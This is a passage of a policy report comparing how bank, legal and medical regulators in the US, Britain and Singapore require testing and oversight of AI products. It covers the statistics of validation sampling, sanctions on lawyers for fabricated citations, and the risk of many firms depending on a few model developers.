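The OCC's framework covers testing, monitoring and vendors, but banks don't have to follow it or assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains. It may still influence banks, because they will probably prepare for questions they know examiners may ask. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells clients that the framework shows what examiners may consider.

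Bank regulators had also begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

But in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another federal bank supervisor, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A loan model that slightly overcharges some borrowers can harm thousands of people without threatening the bank's finances, so examiners with this focus could miss it. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the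 financial system*).

### Testing a model from the outside

Under the April guidance, banks should validate a vendor's model even when the vendor keeps the code secret. They should learn what they can about its design and data, then check its results. The Federal Reserve accepts that comparing a model with other models may sometimes be more practical than examining the theory behind it. These methods also work for generative AI, even though the guidance doesn't cover it.

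Suppose a bank buys a product that summarises loan files, and the bank's main worry is that a summary will leave out a debt. Its validators could take 300 old files in which staff have already identified every debt. They should include difficult files, such as poor scans and files that mention a debt only in a footnote. They would then run the files through the product and compare each summary with the known debts.

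If no summary misses a debt, the validators can be about 95% confident that the true rate of missed debts is below 1% for files like these. That may not be good enough, because at a bank with 20,000 applications a year, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 200 incomplete summaries.

The validators can then change one detail at a time. A summary shouldn't change in substance because the applicant has a different name or the pages are in a different order. Researchers used the same method to find racial bias in mortgage recommendations, without access to the models' internals. The bank could also run the files through a rival model and examine every case where the two models disagree, although this would miss any mistake that both make.

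Testing has to continue after the product goes into use, because the developer may change the model. The bank should keep the 300 files and run them again after each change. It should also check new files at random, but a small sample is slow to reveal a problem. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, a bank that checks 50 files a month would find three errors on average instead of one. In about one month in five, it would find at most one and notice no difference.

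This kind of testing measures how often the product fails on the cases the bank thought to include, but it doesn't show why the product fails. That matters in lending because American law requires a lender to tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, whatever model it used. A bank can avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from the file and leaving the decision to a simpler model it can explain.

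### Britain and Singapore

British guidance on bank models is broader than American guidance. Since May 2024 the Bank of England has expected larger banks to classify, independently validate and monitor their models. Its definition includes models whose output isn't a number, so it can cover a tool that summarises loan files. A named senior manager must also take responsibility for model risk, and regulators can fine or ban senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

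In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposes the public to potentially serious harm. They asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. They also called for stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

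The committee can't impose any of this. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England, in its April reply, rejected the "wait and see" label and said it wanted responsible use of AI to thrive. The disagreement is partly about what existing rules already require. The duty to take reasonable steps gives a senior manager a reason to test an AI product, but without guidance neither the manager nor the FCA can say how much testing is reasonable.

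The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Requirements on oversight and risk management begin in October 2027. Those on controls over the life of a product, and on the skills a firm needs, begin a year later. Linklaters' *Singapore* reports that the original proposal gave firms 12 months in total.

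In March the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a toolkit, developed with 24 banks, insurers and other companies, to help firms prepare (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). Shared tools like this reduce the duplicated work that makes testing so expensive for small institutions. Disregarding the regulator's guidelines isn't an offence, but the regulator can consider it when assessing how risky a firm is.

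### Lawyers answer for their tools

Legal regulators focus on the person who uses AI. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. They must protect clients' confidential information, supervise colleagues who use AI and correct false statements to a court. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities can suspend or disbar lawyers who break their binding rules, which are largely based on the association's model rules.

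How carefully a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives an example close to local evaluation, in which a lawyer uses AI to summarise many contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate.

This is sensible, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. If a tool summarizes one contract in 20 incorrectly, a lawyer who tries it on 30 contracts has about a one in five chance of seeing no mistakes. The lawyer might then rely on it for 1,000 contracts, and about 50 of the summaries would be faulty.

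In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules already covers invented cases, whether they came from a chatbot or a careless assistant. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. Some judges have added orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use or confirm that they checked its output. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a similar rule but decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

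Penalties have become harsher since the $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama found in *Johnson v. Dunn* that fines weren't deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She didn't punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI.

#### The Ayinde ruling

The English High Court set out its approach to fake citations in June 2025, when it decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. In the second case, a claim for £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI, and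 his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but chose not to begin them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. It also listed the penalties available in future cases, from a public warning to a police investigation. In the most serious cases, a lawyer who deliberately gives a court false material could be guilty of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

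The judges also said that more guidance alone would not be enough. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to make sure that lawyers comply, and courts will ask at future hearings whether they did. This gives firms a reason to train staff and check citations, but a firm could meet the requirement without measuring how often its research tool misreports a real case.

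#### The maker of the tool

None of these duties obliges OpenAI, Thomson Reuters or Harvey to test a product before selling it to lawyers. A law firm can demand test results as a customer, but a small one has little bargaining power. Contract and consumer law still apply if a company advertises accuracy its product doesn't have.

One exception is a product that is itself the law firm. In May 2025 the English regulator of solicitors authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. Before approving it, the regulator wanted to know how the firm would check quality and prevent AI errors. The system doesn't propose case law, where invented citations are most likely, and named solicitors remain responsible for its work. Such prior approval is rare in law. Garfield.Law needed it because it wanted to provide legal services directly, and a company that sells the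 same software to solicitors wouldn't need permission.

American evidence rules could also create some demand for testing. In August 2025 a committee of the federal courts published a draft rule for parties that rely on AI output as evidence without an expert witness. They would have to show that the output is reliable, which would require data about the product's performance. The draft covers evidence, such as an AI analysis of a video, but not the legal research behind a brief.

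### Comparing the duties

The table compares what regulators require before and after a product goes into use. "Expected" means a regulator could hold the item's absence against the institution.

| Product | Approval by a regulator | Independent validation | Monitoring | Who is personally exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device with AI (US) | Usually | FDA reviews the maker's evidence | Maker must report serious harm and some faults | Clinician, for negligence |
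| Scribe or exempt decision support (US) | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | Clinician, for negligence |
| Traditional credit model at a large bank (US) | No | Recommended | Recommended | Rarely anyone |
| Generative AI at a bank (US) | No | Left to the bank | Left to the bank | Rarely anyone |
| Credit model at a large bank (Britain) | No | Expected | Expected | Named senior manager |
| Legal research tool (US and England) | No | None | None | Lawyer who uses it |

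Personal liability tends to be strongest where testing requirements are weakest. A lawyer can lose their career over a false citation, yet nobody has to measure how often an AI tool produces one. Liability encourages people to check each answer, but checking answers one at a time wouldn't have exposed the pattern that Massachusetts alleged at Earnest.

Duties also differ within a sector. A hospital may use a device that regulators have reviewed and an AI scribe that they haven't. Similarly, an American bank may validate its credit scores under detailed guidance but decide for itself how to test a chatbot. If the bank tests one much more thoroughly than the other, the rules or the products probably explain the difference.

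### Concern is not a budget

Regulators' documents are poor evidence of underfunding, because regulators write guidance when something worries them and none of these documents measures what hospitals, banks or law firms spend on testing. The Treasury Committee received 84 written submissions and letters from six AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It used them to judge whether regulators were doing enough, not whether banks were spending enough.

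Withdrawn guidance is no better as evidence. When the American agencies replaced SR 11-7, they cited experience, feedback from industry and advances in modelling. They didn't say that banks had solved the problem or run out of money to work on it. Wealthy developers could in principle lobby for weaker rules, which would be another way for concentrated investment to reduce safety work, but the agencies' stated reasons don't show that this happened.

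The 2026 changes make it possible to test how much rules matter. American guidance on traditional models lost much of its force in April, while British expectations stayed in place. Large banks in both countries face the same concentration of investment in foundation model developers. If American banks cut their validation teams over the next two years and British ones don't, weaker rules would be a likely reason. The opposite test will be possible in Singapore, where firms will come under new requirements from October 2027 while buying from the same developers as firms elsewhere.

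### Dependence on a few developers

Financial regulators have named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a risk. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, listed it among its main concerns. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (October 2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that advances in AI were making regulators pay more attention to banks' dependence on outside technology companies.

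Regulators have good reason to worry about concentration even if the dominant models are no worse than the alternatives. Suppose that each of five models independently has a one in ten chance of a hidden flaw that makes it misread a certain kind of income. If 100 banks are split evenly among the five, an average of ten banks will have the flaw, and the chance that all 100 have it is one in 100,000. If all of them use one model, the average is still ten, but there is a one in ten chance that every bank makes the same mistake.

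The US Federal Reserve addresses a smaller version of this problem by advising each bank to consider whether several of its models rely on the same data or methods and could fail together. A bank that follows this advice may discover that its chatbot, loan summaries and fraud alerts all use one developer's model. Only a regulator could find out how many other banks are in the same position.

Medical and legal regulators have said much less than financial regulators about many products relying on the same model. The FDA's conditions for decision support apply to one product at a time, and Opinion 512 concerns one lawyer's choice of tool. A flaw in a model behind several AI scribes could affect hospitals across the country, but no medical regulator has a list of which scribes use which model.

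Financial regulators worry that many banks relying on the same developer could fail together or lose a service they need. This concern also differs from the claim that foundation models draw money away from sector safety. A bank could spend heavily on testing and still face this danger, because it can't make its competitors choose another developer.

British law offers a partial remedy. The Treasury can designate a technology company as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators supervise the services it provides to banks. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. In January the Treasury had yet to designate any company, according to Vixio's *Lawmakers Warn UK’s AI Oversight in Financial Services is Too Passive*. In April it expected to make its first decisions during the year. Regulators could require a designated company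 to report serious incidents and to test whether it can keep its services running through a cyberattack. The regime covers resilience, so it wouldn't require a developer to measure how often its model omits a debt from a loan summary.
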